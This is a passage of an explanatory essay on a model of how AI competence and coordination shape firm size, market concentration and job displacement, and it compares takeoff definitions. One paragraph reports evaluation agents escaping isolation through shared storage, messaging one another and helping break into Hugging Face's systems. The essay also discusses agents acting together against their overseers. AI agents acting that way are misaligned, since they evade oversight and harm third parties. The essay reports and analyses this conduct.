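The exponential factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and levels off at about 5.75. The factor $(1+m)^c$ is what workers gain by building on their colleagues' output, and $1/(1+m)$ is what they lose by spreading their attention over more colleagues. The product of these last two factors is $(1+m)^{c-1}$. If $c$ is below 1, this product shrinks as the firm grows, so output per worker rises at first, while dividing the work still brings large gains, and later falls.

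The peak is where the derivative of the logarithm is zero:

$$\frac{1.75}{(1+m)^2} - \frac{1-c}{1+m} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1.$$

| Average coordination $c$ | Best size $m^*$ | Output per worker at that size, for each unit of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.91 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |
| 1 | No finite best size | Approaches 5.75 as the firm grows |
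| Above 1 | No finite best size | Grows without limit |

When the coordination level is above 1, the gain from building on colleagues' work exceeds the loss from divided attention at every firm size. Each added worker makes the others more productive, so output per worker never peaks. Imas and colleagues call 1 the coordination threshold and describe AI above it as "supercooperative".

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best firm size. Doubling everyone's skills doubles output per worker but gives a firm with the same mix of workers no reason to grow. Coordination, however, strongly affects the best size. If the coordination level $c$ rose by 0.01 a year from 0.90, the best size would be 16.5 at the start, 34 after five years, 174 after nine and unlimited after ten. Steady progress in coordination would therefore make firm size grow hyperbolically.

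Productivity would change much less than firm size. As the coordination level rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the best firm size grows 29-fold, while output per worker doesn't quite double, a gain that would look like a decade of respectable growth.

A firm's growth can also lead to further growth. Raising average coordination by 0.01 adds about 2 per cent to the output of a firm of six, but about 5 per cent to that of a firm of 174. So once AI coordinates better than people, the larger a firm is, the more reason it has to replace people with AI. This raises its average coordination, which lets it grow further. While AI still coordinates worse than people, replacing them lowers the average and holds growth back.

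### How a human team can beat a more capable AI

Six coders produce a total of 21.8 units working separately and 29.8 if they form a firm. Six coders and six writers produce 59.5 if the coders form one firm and the writers another. But if each firm has three coders and three writers, it averages 5 in both coding and writing, so its competence rises from 1.8 to 5 and total output rises to 165.3, even though no individual's skills have improved. Merging the two balanced firms would reduce output to 158.9, which illustrates Coase's limit on firm size.

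The coordinators have the lowest competence when tested alone. When one joins each balanced firm, the firm's competence falls from 5 to 4.4, but its output rises from 82.7 to 91.0. A seventh member with equally poor skills but only a specialist's coordination would have raised output to about 85.

Imas and colleagues call the advantage of such teams "mosaic intelligence". The average person in the example, tested alone, has a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 0.78. An AI with a skill of 4 at both coding and writing would have more than twice the competence of any individual person. But with average human coordination, its copies would produce at most 11.7 units each, compared with 13.8 for each member of a balanced human team. At equal cost per worker, the human team would be better value until the AI's competence reached 4.7. Adding copies doesn't help, because a group of identical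 workers has the same average skills as one of them.

This disadvantage depends on there being only one kind of AI. A developer could train one model with skills of 9 and 1 and another with skills of 1 and 9, and a firm could combine them just as it combines people. Companies can already choose from many different models, so complementary skills may protect human teams less than the example suggests.

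The companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), supports the idea with a test of real people. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report, 100 people answered questions on mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs.

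In the model's economy, pairing each coder with a writer beats random pairing of the twelve specialists by 41 per cent, which is close to the gain the test found. The lack of correlation between fields is more surprising, since psychologists usually find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Noisy scores would weaken any correlation, and a hundred people is a small sample. A good result for pairs on a test is also weak evidence about firms, where the difficulty is getting much larger groups to combine their strengths.

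### The four regimes

Imas and colleagues divide AI into four regimes by competence and coordination. The table lists each regime with the AI they use to illustrate it.

| Regime | Competence | Coordination | Skill and coordination of the AI in the example | Best size of an AI-only firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person's, but not above the best people at every task | At least the average person's, but below 1 | 1.69 and 0.78 | 7 |
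| Supercompetent | Above everyone's at every task | No more than 1 | 12 and 0.78 | 7 |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best people's at every task | Above 1 | 1.69 and 1.60 | No limit |
| Superintelligent | Above everyone's at every task | Above everyone's, and above 1 | 12 and 1.05 | No limit |

In the example, going from minimal AGI to supercompetence raises output per copy from 4.9 to 35.2 but doesn't change the best size of an AI-only firm. In a summary of the project, Imas suggests that the visible transformation may come from better coordination, which most benchmarks don't yet track.

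Both ends of the scale are lower than in other definitions. Minimal AGI only has to match the average person tested alone, whereas AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence only has to be slightly better than the best people at each task, as long as its coordination is above 1, though the word usually means AI that is far better than them.

The paper also gives a more general set of definitions, under which AI is superintelligent if it exceeds every combination of human abilities, even if its coordination is not above 1. An AI with skills of 12 and a coordination of 0.98, slightly better than the best human coordinator in the example, is superintelligent by the general definition but only supercompetent by the table's. Its firms work best with 86.5 copies (the model allows fractions of a worker). The table's definition is more useful for dating a takeoff,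 because it puts the boundary where firms become able to grow without limit.

### When one firm supplies the whole market

The paper's main result about market structure applies whenever a very large firm's output is roughly proportional to $m^\gamma$, where the exponent $\gamma$ depends on who works there. The formula in the example is one such case, with $\gamma$ equal to average coordination.

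If $\gamma$ is below 1 for a firm made entirely of AI, every firm's share of total output shrinks towards zero as the market grows without limit, because the industry meets extra demand by adding more firms. If $\gamma$ is above 1, almost all output eventually comes from firms about as large as the entire market. Imas and colleagues measure this concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares, so a hundred equal firms score 0.01 and a monopoly scores 1. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the score approaches 1 as the market grows. The result doesn't cover the case where $\gamma$ is exactly 1.

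To produce a quantity $Q$, the giant firm needs resources proportional to $Q^{1/\gamma}$. When $\gamma$ is 1.05, making ten times as much costs only about nine times as much, so a larger firm can charge less than its smaller rivals.

This advantage requires a large enough market. The example includes a "deep" market, whose buyers will take any amount at a price of 0.3, and a "niche" market, whose buyers will take at most 200 units. Fewer than four copies of the example's superintelligent AI could produce 200 units, so they would gain little from scale, and some human firms survive alongside them.

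However, the coordination threshold of 1 is exact only for a market of unlimited size. In a small market, one firm can become big enough to supply everyone before coordination reaches 1. For example, an AI with skills of 3 and a coordination of 0.96 has a best firm size of about 43 copies. A firm of that size would make 610 units, four times what the niche market buys in that case.

Even in a large market, AI only slightly above the threshold gains little from scale. Splitting a very large firm into two equal halves raises the cost of the same output by a factor of $2^{1-1/\gamma}$. The increase is 0.7 per cent when $\gamma$ is 1.01, 3.4 per cent when it is 1.05, and 30 per cent when it is 1.60. A regulator could break up a monopoly with a $\gamma$ of 1.01 at almost no cost to consumers, and a rival with slightly better service might survive without help.

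A comparison with supercompetent AI also shows that how far AI gets past the threshold matters much more than whether it crosses it. The supercompetent AI in the example produces 35.2 units per copy in a firm of seven. An AI with average human competence could match that in a firm of 11 if its coordination were 1.60, but it would need about 400,000 copies at 1.10 and about $10^{56}$ at 1.01.

A firm that dominates its market need not keep growing. Once it supplies nearly all demand, better coordination lets it produce the same amount with fewer agents. In the model, the number of agents in a firm rises sharply around the threshold and then falls. Someone counting agents could therefore conclude that the transformation had reversed when the firm was as dominant as ever, so market share is the better indicator.

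### How well AI agents coordinate now

Most of the studies Imas and colleagues cite suggest that coordination is well below 1. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or failed to check results properly. A high failure rate alone doesn't show that teams do worse than single agents, but Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two. On tasks that require planning in sequence, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent, and uncoordinated teams amplified errors up to 17-fold. Both studies tested models that are now old.

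The philosopher Toby Ord's analysis from September 2026 comes closest to estimating the model's exponent. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Ord reports that a team of four agents needed twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one agent to get the same result. Because the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents achieved only about as much as having a single agent do three to five times as much work.

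Imas and colleagues take this to mean an exponent of 0.48 to 0.68. The example's formula then gives a best firm size of 2.4 to 4.5 copies. But Ord's measure only loosely matches theirs, because Ord compares amounts of computation, whereas the model concerns the value of what a firm produces. The estimate also leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a large part of the reason to use a team.

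Ord's exponent is much closer to $\lambda$ in Trammell and Korinek's growth model, which measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Ord had hoped the exponent would be lower for AI agents, because the value he found suggests that teams of agents make an intelligence explosion more likely. A coordination level well below 1 could therefore be enough to speed up a capability takeoff, even though it would keep firms small.

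*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) mentions that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single problem. This was the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the agents solved it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in September 2026.

This doesn't show that coordination had passed 1, because the threshold concerns output per agent, which can fall while a team's total output keeps rising. With a coordination of 0.68 in the example's formula, a team of 10,000 produces about 280 times as much as the best small team, but only an eighth as much per agent. That may be well worth it for a famous unsolved problem, but a firm that made ordinary products this way would lose to smaller competitors.

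OpenAI's researchers describe coordination as a weak point. Imas and colleagues report their observation that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the work. In a September interview, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, rather than to single agents' greater competence on long tasks.

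Coordination could still improve quickly. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to spend a long time working out how to organise agents, much as they do when they build a company. He now thinks he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work too. Researchers at Harvard had some success improving coordination with market-like rules. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents used these rules to coordinate on tasks in mathematics, finance and scientific research, and gradually took on specialised roles. But in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large teams of agents will bring dramatic gains in capability.

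One incident is hard to place on the model's scale. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the agents would be graded. About 700 of the agents then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

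Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents weren't carrying out their assigned tasks, which is right if coordination is judged by useful output. But hundreds of agents acting together against the wishes of the people in charge are also coordinating, and this kind of coordination matters most for whether people can intervene during a takeoff. Davenport argues that people can supervise perhaps ten agents at most. A measure based on what firms sell could stay low while agents became better at acting together against the people in charge.

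Evidence from real companies is also ambiguous. Imas and colleagues cite studies finding that start-ups built around AI employ about 25 per cent fewer people than similar firms and have flatter hierarchies. They consider this consistent with AI that is competent but poor at coordinating. However, firm size in their model includes AI copies as well as people, so a start-up with fifteen employees and two hundred agents would count as large despite its small payroll.

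The paper therefore recommends recording what firms spend on AI agents as well as on staff. It also proposes a new kind of benchmark that would give each copy of a model the same computing power and measure how output changes as the number of copies increases. If output per copy kept rising at every scale tested, that would be the first good evidence of supercooperative AI.

### What the model leaves out

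Such a benchmark couldn't fully settle the matter, because the threshold concerns firms of unlimited size. A team of 10,000 might become more productive with every added agent, but a team of ten million could still hit a new bottleneck. The general result assumes that a single exponent describes all sufficiently large firms with the same mix of workers. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula in the example is "a little 'ad hoc'", and nobody has estimated its constant of 1.75 from data.

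The model also simplifies the price of AI by assuming that firms can rent as many copies as they like at a constant price. A firm that supplied a large part of the world economy might need a large part of the world's chips, and its demand would make them more expensive. This could stop its growth even if its agents coordinated perfectly.

The model also covers only half of Coase's comparison. He weighed the cost of organising work inside a firm against the cost of buying it from outside, and AI could reduce both. If agents became very good at finding suppliers, negotiating contracts and checking the results, a network of small firms might do as well as one giant firm. The Kempner Institute's agents coordinate partly through something like a market. The model can't show which effect would be stronger, because its firms sell to final buyers but don't buy work from one another.

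*What fully automated firms will look like* gives another reason to doubt that one firm would take over the economy. A firm's internal plans need an outside check, which profits and losses now provide. As the firm replaces more of the market with its own planning, its plans may drift away from what customers want. Coordination would then get worse as the firm grew, but in the model, coordination depends only on who works there.

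Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent what they call a "firm singularity". Some of these obstacles would be much weaker than others if coordination rose far above 1. A 30 per cent cost advantage is a strong incentive to build more capacity or renegotiate a contract, but it wouldn't exempt a firm from a law against monopolies.

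Finally, the model compares the economy at different levels of AI ability, but it doesn't include how long AI takes to get from one level to the next or how long firms take to reorganise. It would give the same final market structure whether coordination rose from 0.99 to 1.05 in a week or over twenty years. The coordination threshold can therefore mark a stage in an impact takeoff, but it can't show whether the takeoff is hard or soft, which depends on speed.

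## When AI firms displace human firms, gradually or suddenly

Human firms can disappear long before AI reaches the coordination threshold, because AI firms only have to make the same products more cheaply. Imas and colleagues model when this happens and whether people then lose their jobs a few at a time or all at once.

### When a human firm is viable

Let $a_H$ be the output per worker of the best human firm and $a_M$ the output per copy of the best AI firm. A copy costs $r$ to run. People won't work for less than an outside wage $\underline{w}$, the value to them of doing something else. When AI firms work best at a modest size, they can meet extra demand by adding more firms at the same cost. Competition then drives the price of the product down to $r/a_M$. At that price a human firm earns $r\,a_H/a_M$ per worker, and it is viable as long as this covers the outside wage:

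$$\frac{a_H}{\underline{w}} \ge \frac{a_M}{r}.$$

In words, human firms survive while their output per unit of cost is at least that of AI firms.

Better AI raises $a_M$, but the condition can also fail without any progress in AI. For example, cheaper computing lowers $r$, and a generous public income would raise $\underline{w}$, in which case people might be happy to leave their firms.

In the model's fourteen-person economy, a balanced team of coders and writers produces 13.8 units per worker. If an AI copy and a person cost the same, AI firms have to produce more than 13.8 units per copy to displace such teams. If people would work for a quarter of what a copy costs, AI firms would have to produce more than 55.

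### A sudden loss of all twelve jobs

Imas and colleagues work through two paths of AI improvement, setting both the outside wage and the cost of a copy at 1. On one path, AI has a skill of 4 at both coding and writing, and its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. The table gives values calculated from the model's formulas for the part of this path where human firms fail.

| AI coordination | Best size of an AI firm | Output per copy | Most a human-only firm can pay | Specialists employed |
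|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 1.13 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 1.01 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 0.88 | 0 |

The exact crossing is at 0.852, where AI firms also make 13.8 per copy. All twelve specialists have jobs just below that level and none do just above it. (The two coordinators are out of work throughout, because at an outside wage of 1 they cost more than they add.)

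This happens well below the coordination threshold of 1. AI firms at the crossing have only about eleven copies each, so a government watching for giant AI firms as a sign of economic transformation would see nothing unusual even when the last human firm closed.

The jump is sharp partly because all the human teams in the example are equally good. If their output instead ranged from 10 per cent below 13.8 to 10 per cent above it, the weakest would fail when AI coordination reached about 0.81 and the strongest at about 0.89. The losses would then be spread over a fairly wide range. AI firms could still displace whole industries quickly if the human firms in them had similar costs.

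Cheaper computing could have the same effect with no change in AI's abilities. At a coordination of 0.80, specialists earn 1.14 working alongside AI in mixed firms, slightly more than a human-only firm could pay. That wage is proportional to the cost of an AI copy. If computing costs fell by an eighth, the wage would drop just below 1 and all twelve specialists would leave.

### A gradual loss inside one firm

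On the other path, AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. The people who still have jobs work alongside AI in a single firm, which supplies the example's niche market. At a skill of 3, the firm has eleven members, 4.58 of them specialists. The number of specialists falls to 2.39 at a skill of 3.15 and is zero from about 3.30 onwards.

The decline is smooth because specialists are more skilled than AI but coordinate less well. A coder and a writer average 5 at each task, compared with AI's 3, but their coordination is only 0.75. At the start of the path, giving another 1 per cent of the firm's places to specialists would raise output by 0.52 per cent through better skills and lower it by 0.52 per cent through worse coordination, so the firm has no reason to change its mix. When AI's skill improves, the gain from employing specialists shrinks, and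 the firm replaces some of them. The remaining specialists' skills are then scarcer and more valuable, so the firm stops before it has replaced them all.

Imas and colleagues start this path after AI has replaced the human-only firms in the niche market, so more than nine of the fourteen people are already out of work. The path shows that the last jobs can disappear smoothly, but not whether the earlier ones did.

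### What makes displacement gradual or sudden

Whether AI displaces people gradually or suddenly depends on whether people and AI are more productive in the same firm or in separate ones, not on whether AI has better skills or better coordination.

Suppose an all-AI firm and an all-human firm can each make at most 10 per worker. If a half-and-half firm can make 12, firms will employ both people and AI, and gradually replace people as AI improves. If it can make only 8, people and AI will work in separate firms. The human firms will then stay in business until AI firms undercut them, and then all the human firms will fail together.

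In mathematical terms, displacement is gradual when $\bar{a}$ is strictly concave and sudden when it is strictly convex. The last person leaves at a different point in each case:

| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Where people work | In mixed firms | In human-only firms |
| Nobody has a job when | $1 + \bar{a}'(0)/\bar{a}(0) \le \underline{w}/r$ | $\bar{a}(1)/\underline{w} < \bar{a}(0)/r$ |
| Meaning | The first person added to an all-AI firm would be worth less than they cost | Human firms produce less per unit of cost than AI firms |

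The condition for sudden displacement is the viability condition in reverse. Imas and colleagues prove this for an economy with one type of person, provided firms of the best size can find enough staff and customers.

Complementary skills favour firms that employ both humans and AIs. Separate firms do better when either humans or AIs are ahead in both skill and coordination, because adding more of the better workers then improves the firm in both ways. A large difference in coordination alone can also make separate firms do better.

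Two of the paper's other examples show that progress in either skill or coordination can displace people gradually or suddenly. In the first, people have a skill of 1.1 and a coordination of 0.985, while AI's coordination is fixed at 0.9999 and its skill rises from 1. Human firms vanish suddenly when AI's skill reaches about 1.08, even though AI is still worse than people at every task. In the second, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, people's coordination is 0.95, and the outside wage is 0.6. A person added to an all-AI firm is worth 0.5 of an AI copy for task work, plus a bonus for coordinating better. As AI coordination improves from 0.80 to 0.88, this bonus falls from 0.14 to 0.10, and people gradually leave. The last one leaves at about 0.88, when a person's total value has fallen to the outside wage.

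The same economy can also go through both kinds of displacement. Better AI coordination can change $\bar{a}$ from concave to convex, in which case unemployment might rise slowly for a time and then spike. So several years of gradual job losses would be weak evidence that later losses will also be gradual.

### Wages before jobs

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. The main example, where the outside wage is 0.25, shows why.

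| AI in the economy | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Specialists employed | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.97 |
| Superintelligent | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 |

Under minimal AGI, specialists' wages fall by 30 per cent and coordinators' by 46 per cent, but everyone keeps their job. Before AI, too few skilled people were available to meet demand, so buyers paid 0.30 per unit and the workers benefited. AI firms can expand until the price drops to their own costs, about 0.20, so what human teams make sells for a third less even though they are as productive as before.

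Coordinators do comparatively well when AI is supercompetent, because they make large numbers of very skilled copies more productive. They lose that advantage once AI coordinates better than they do.

Specialists are less secure than the last row suggests. They have lost about 94 per cent of their pay, and their teams would fail if the price that covers firms' costs in the niche market, where they work, fell by only another 7 per cent. Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens to employment as superintelligence improves further.

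How far wages fall also depends on what people buy. The model measures wages against the cost of running a copy, which stays fixed. Measured in units of the product instead, a specialist's wage would rise from 13.8 before AI to 14.4 under minimal AGI, and only the coordinators' wage would fall, from 8.0 to 6.4. People would be worse off mainly to the extent that they spend their wages on things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as land.

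Evidence from real labour markets doesn't clearly show that wages move first. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent, while starting wages fell by 4.2 per cent. Most of the lost employment came from reduced hiring. Employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut pay, whereas wages in the model adjust immediately. Both the volume of work and earnings fell on online freelance platforms, where people compete with AI without a team around them.

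### Investment, demand and training

Other economists have found different thresholds for firms, as well as forces that could speed up or slow down displacement. Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, asks when it becomes worthwhile for a firm to adopt AI at all. Firms have to spend at least a share $k$ of their output on things like data systems, legal compliance and reorganisation before AI improves their technology. If a firm invests a share $\alpha$ of its output, and each unit beyond $k$ returns $R$ units later (after allowing for the delay), its profit from adopting AI is proportional to

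$$R(\alpha - k) - \alpha.$$

The return $R$ is higher when workers have trained more, and workers train more when they expect firms to adopt AI. This can produce two self-fulfilling outcomes. Suppose that $k$ is 10 per cent of output and firms can invest at most 25 per cent. If workers expect no AI and train little, $R$ might be 1.5. Firms would then lose 2.5 per cent of output by adopting AI, so they don't adopt it, as the workers expected. If workers expect AI and train more, $R$ might be 2. Firms would then gain 5 per cent by adopting AI, so they do. If $k$ fell to 5 per cent, firms would adopt AI even with poorly trained workers, and only the second outcome would remain.

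These figures are invented, and Suzusho offers no estimate of $k$, which would be hard to measure. The minimum viable investment is higher than $k$, because a firm that invested exactly $k$ would get nothing back. One of Suzusho's formal conditions for high growth doesn't account for this. With $k$ at 10 per cent and $R$ at 2, a firm has to invest more than 20 per cent to make a profit.

Suzusho's threshold concerns whether AI adoption is viable, while the one in *Organizing Intelligence* concerns whether human firms are viable. AI does not displace anyone in Suzusho's model, because every firm still needs workers and the workers become more valuable. But the model shows that two economies with the same AI can reach very different outcomes because people's expectations differ. It can't show how quickly an economy might switch between outcomes, since each one, once established, persists from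 one generation to the next.

Competition may push firms to automate faster than is good for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that a firm keeps all the savings when it replaces a worker but bears only part of the loss when that worker stops spending. With five equal firms, for example, replacing a worker might save a firm 10 and cost the five a total of 15 in lost sales, or 3 each. Any one firm gains 7 by replacing a worker, but if all five do it, each saves 10, loses 15 and ends up 5 worse off. The argument holds only if displaced workers are slow to find other income.

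Imas and colleagues leave this effect out, because demand in their model doesn't depend on wages. Including it might speed up displacement while many firms compete. A single firm that supplied the whole market would bear the entire loss of 15, so it would have a reason to automate less.

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes an obstacle to replacing workers within firms. AI often has to learn a job from the person who does it, and that person can withhold information or deal with customers where the system can't record them. In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' keystrokes and screens to train its AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had scaled it back by June. In Gans and Landry's model, a firm that pays only wages may train its AI more slowly than is efficient. Workers who train their replacements earn more than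 they would without AI, a possible exception to the rule that wages fall first.

The need for employees' cooperation is probably a bigger obstacle to gradual displacement than to sudden displacement. A company that replaces its own staff with AI needs their help, but a new AI firm can undercut human firms without help from their employees, as long as its AI has already learned the work elsewhere.

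### Displacement compared with takeoff

Imas and colleagues use "gradual" and "sudden" to describe how employment changes as AI improves, and their model doesn't include time. The terms don't correspond to "soft" and "hard", and the paper doesn't call either path a takeoff.

A sudden displacement could give people far more time to prepare than a gradual one, depending on how fast skill and coordination rise. On the gradual path, the last specialists lose their jobs while AI's skill rises by 10 per cent. That would take seven weeks if skill doubled every year, and more than nine years if it grew by 1 per cent a year. On the sudden path, coordination has to rise from 0.80 to 0.852 before any specialist loses a job. If it rose by 0.01 a year, people would have about five years of warning, during which specialists' wages would fall by 12 per cent. If it rose by 0.01 a week, they would have five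 weeks.

A model with dates can be compared more directly with takeoff. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces three possible paths to 2030. In all three, displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. The timing of these paths depends on the speed of AI progress that Korinek and colleagues assume. Dating the paths in *Organizing Intelligence* would require a similar assumption.

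Sudden displacement is closer to a discontinuous takeoff than to a hard one, but the discontinuity is in AI's impact. AI's abilities improve smoothly even on the path where all twelve specialists lose their jobs. A forecaster who extrapolated those abilities perfectly but didn't know human firms' costs could still miss the sudden drop in employment.

Hard takeoff in the original alignment sense is about whether people can correct AI, which is separate from whether they have jobs. An AI could escape its developers' control while every specialist was still employed, and AI firms could replace every human firm while the AI firms' owners could still switch off every copy of the AI.

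People may still be able to intervene in the displacement itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation, to make each firm pay for the demand it destroys. In the fourteen-person economy, a tax on computing could also keep human firms viable. If AI's skill is 4 and its coordination is 0.90, a tax of about 14 per cent would be enough. The necessary tax would be 67 per cent if coordination were just below 1. Above 1, in a market of unlimited size, no tax rate would be high enough, because output per copy keeps rising as the AI firm grows.

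## What the same scenarios count as under each definition

An economist and an alignment researcher could describe the same year of AI progress very differently. This section applies each definition to the four invented scenarios below.

- A, the hidden laboratory. A company's AI reaches human level in January, two years after AI could first do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. It takes over the company's AI research and is superintelligent by July, progress that would have taken eight years at the earlier pace. The company uses it only for research, and world output keeps growing by 3 per cent a year for another five years.
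- B, the coordinated firms. Models improve at individual tasks as steadily as before, but they become much better at working together. AI firms had been gaining 2 percentage points of a large market each year. They now go from 10 per cent of it to all of it in a single year.
- C, the long acceleration. AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks at the start and all of them in year 15, and is superintelligent in year 20. Over those twenty years, annual growth in world output rises smoothly from 3 to 100 per cent. In year 12, one project's lead becomes decisive.
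- D, the rapid spread. AI can do a quarter of cognitive tasks and stops improving. Employers adopt it everywhere within five years, while output grows by 10 per cent a year. Growth then falls back to 3 per cent.

| Definition | A. Hidden laboratory | B. Coordinated firms | C. Long acceleration | D. Rapid spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong wiki: time from human level to superintelligence | Hard | No takeoff | Soft | No takeoff |
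| Bostrom: the same, in three classes | Moderate | No takeoff | Moderate | No takeoff |
| Barrett and Baum: room to intervene | Hard for outsiders, perhaps not for staff | No takeoff | Soft, but outsiders' chance ends in year 12 | No takeoff |
| AI Impacts: break with the capability trend | 7½ years, not substantial | None | None | None |
| One project's decisive lead | Probably | No | Yes | No |
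| Christiano: doublings of output | No verdict for years | No verdict | Slow | No verdict |
| Davidson: 20 to 100 per cent of tasks | 2 years, over by January | Share of tasks rises | 15 years | Begins but never ends |
| Cotra: pace of physical technology | No change for years | No takeoff | Slow | No takeoff |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Crossed | Not crossed | Perhaps crossed | Not crossed |
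| Imas and colleagues: coordination threshold | Unknown | Need not be crossed | Unknown | Not crossed |
| Imas and colleagues: loss of human firms | None for years | Sudden | Gradual or sudden | Gradual or sudden |

The hidden laboratory is a hard takeoff by the wiki's time limit, but Christiano's test can't classify it while output stays on trend. If the company eventually released its system and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast. By that time the superintelligence would be six years old. Davidson's takeoff, meanwhile, is over before the company's secret six months begin, because it ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks. (It would end later if the world didn't have enough computers to run the necessary copies.)

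Bostrom's definition puts the long acceleration and the hidden laboratory in the same class, takeoffs that last "months or years". He measures from the arrival of human-level AI, which comes in year 15 of the long acceleration, so only the last five years count. The hidden laboratory's takeoff lasts six months.

By Christiano's test, the long acceleration is clearly slow. Output first doubles within four years over years 9 to 12, and first doubles within a single year in year 20. But the leading project gains its decisive advantage in year 12, so outsiders lose the power to stop it just as the first four-year doubling appears in the statistics. The scenario assumes that rivals fail to catch up in all that time. RAND describes one view that they would catch up by investing and imitating, and a competing view that an AGI leader could entrench itself permanently. A decisive lead is harder to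 believe in a long takeoff than in a short one, unless the lead itself helps the leader pull further ahead.

The coordinated firms cause a discontinuity in impact but not in task skills. AI firms would have needed 45 years to gain the remaining 90 per cent of the market at 2 percentage points a year. They gain it in one year, which puts their market share 44 years ahead of trend, more than four times AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. World output may hardly change. AI firms are producing only slightly more per unit of cost when human firms first fail, so replacing human firms adds little output by itself.

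Davidson's measure does change in this case, even though the models' skills improve no faster than before. It counts a task as one AI can "readily" do only if organisations would profit from arranging for AI to do it. While AI firms were less productive than human ones, replacing a whole human firm with an AI firm would have lost money. Better coordination makes the replacement profitable, so much of the market's work may come to count as tasks AI can readily do within a year.

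In the rapid-spread scenario, output is 39 per cent above its old trend after five years, a bigger boom than most rich countries have ever had. Most definitions do not count this as a takeoff, because AI never does more than a quarter of tasks. Human firms could still fail in large numbers if computing became cheap enough.

### What alignment researchers and economists want to know

Alignment researchers ask whether people can still correct or stop AI systems. They track the most capable system in existence because a single system might be enough to make that impossible, even if it has only been used inside one building.

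Economists ask what happens to output, wages and market structure. An AI system affects these when somebody uses it and competitors have to respond. An AI that does an accountant's work perfectly for $500 an hour may matter a great deal to an alignment researcher, but it won't lower many accountants' wages. Imas and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks, which usually test one agent in isolation even though economic competition is between organisations.

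The choice of definition affects policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capabilities, since a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic changes. A government that tracked only output and wages would have no reason to act on the hidden laboratory for five years, and one that tracked only the best models would miss the coordinated firms. Sarma and colleagues also describe 2024 war games in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

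### How tightly takeoff and diffusion are linked

Sarma and colleagues call takeoff and diffusion "related but distinct". They use takeoff for how quickly capabilities improve and diffusion for how quickly existing capabilities transform the economy. The hidden laboratory scenario combines rapid takeoff with slow diffusion, while the rapid spread is diffusion without takeoff. Christiano's test measures the two together, so it can't classify either scenario in progress.

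People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think AI progress and its effects on the world are tightly linked, because companies will release each improvement and its effects will be visible before the next big one arrives. People who expect a rapid takeoff think this link could break, because a feedback loop inside a laboratory might compress years of progress into months or weeks. Another view is that bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory could put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence, in which case even slow diffusion could keep up.

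Much of this dispute depends on what a laboratory needs from the rest of the world. A company can't get far ahead of what it has released if it has to sell its current model to pay for the next one's chips, or if it needs data from its customers. But if better software on the same chips is enough to keep research accelerating, the company doesn't have to sell anything. The condition for a software-driven explosion, on which Tadepalli's estimates were split almost evenly, is therefore also close to a condition for a laboratory to get far ahead of what it has released.

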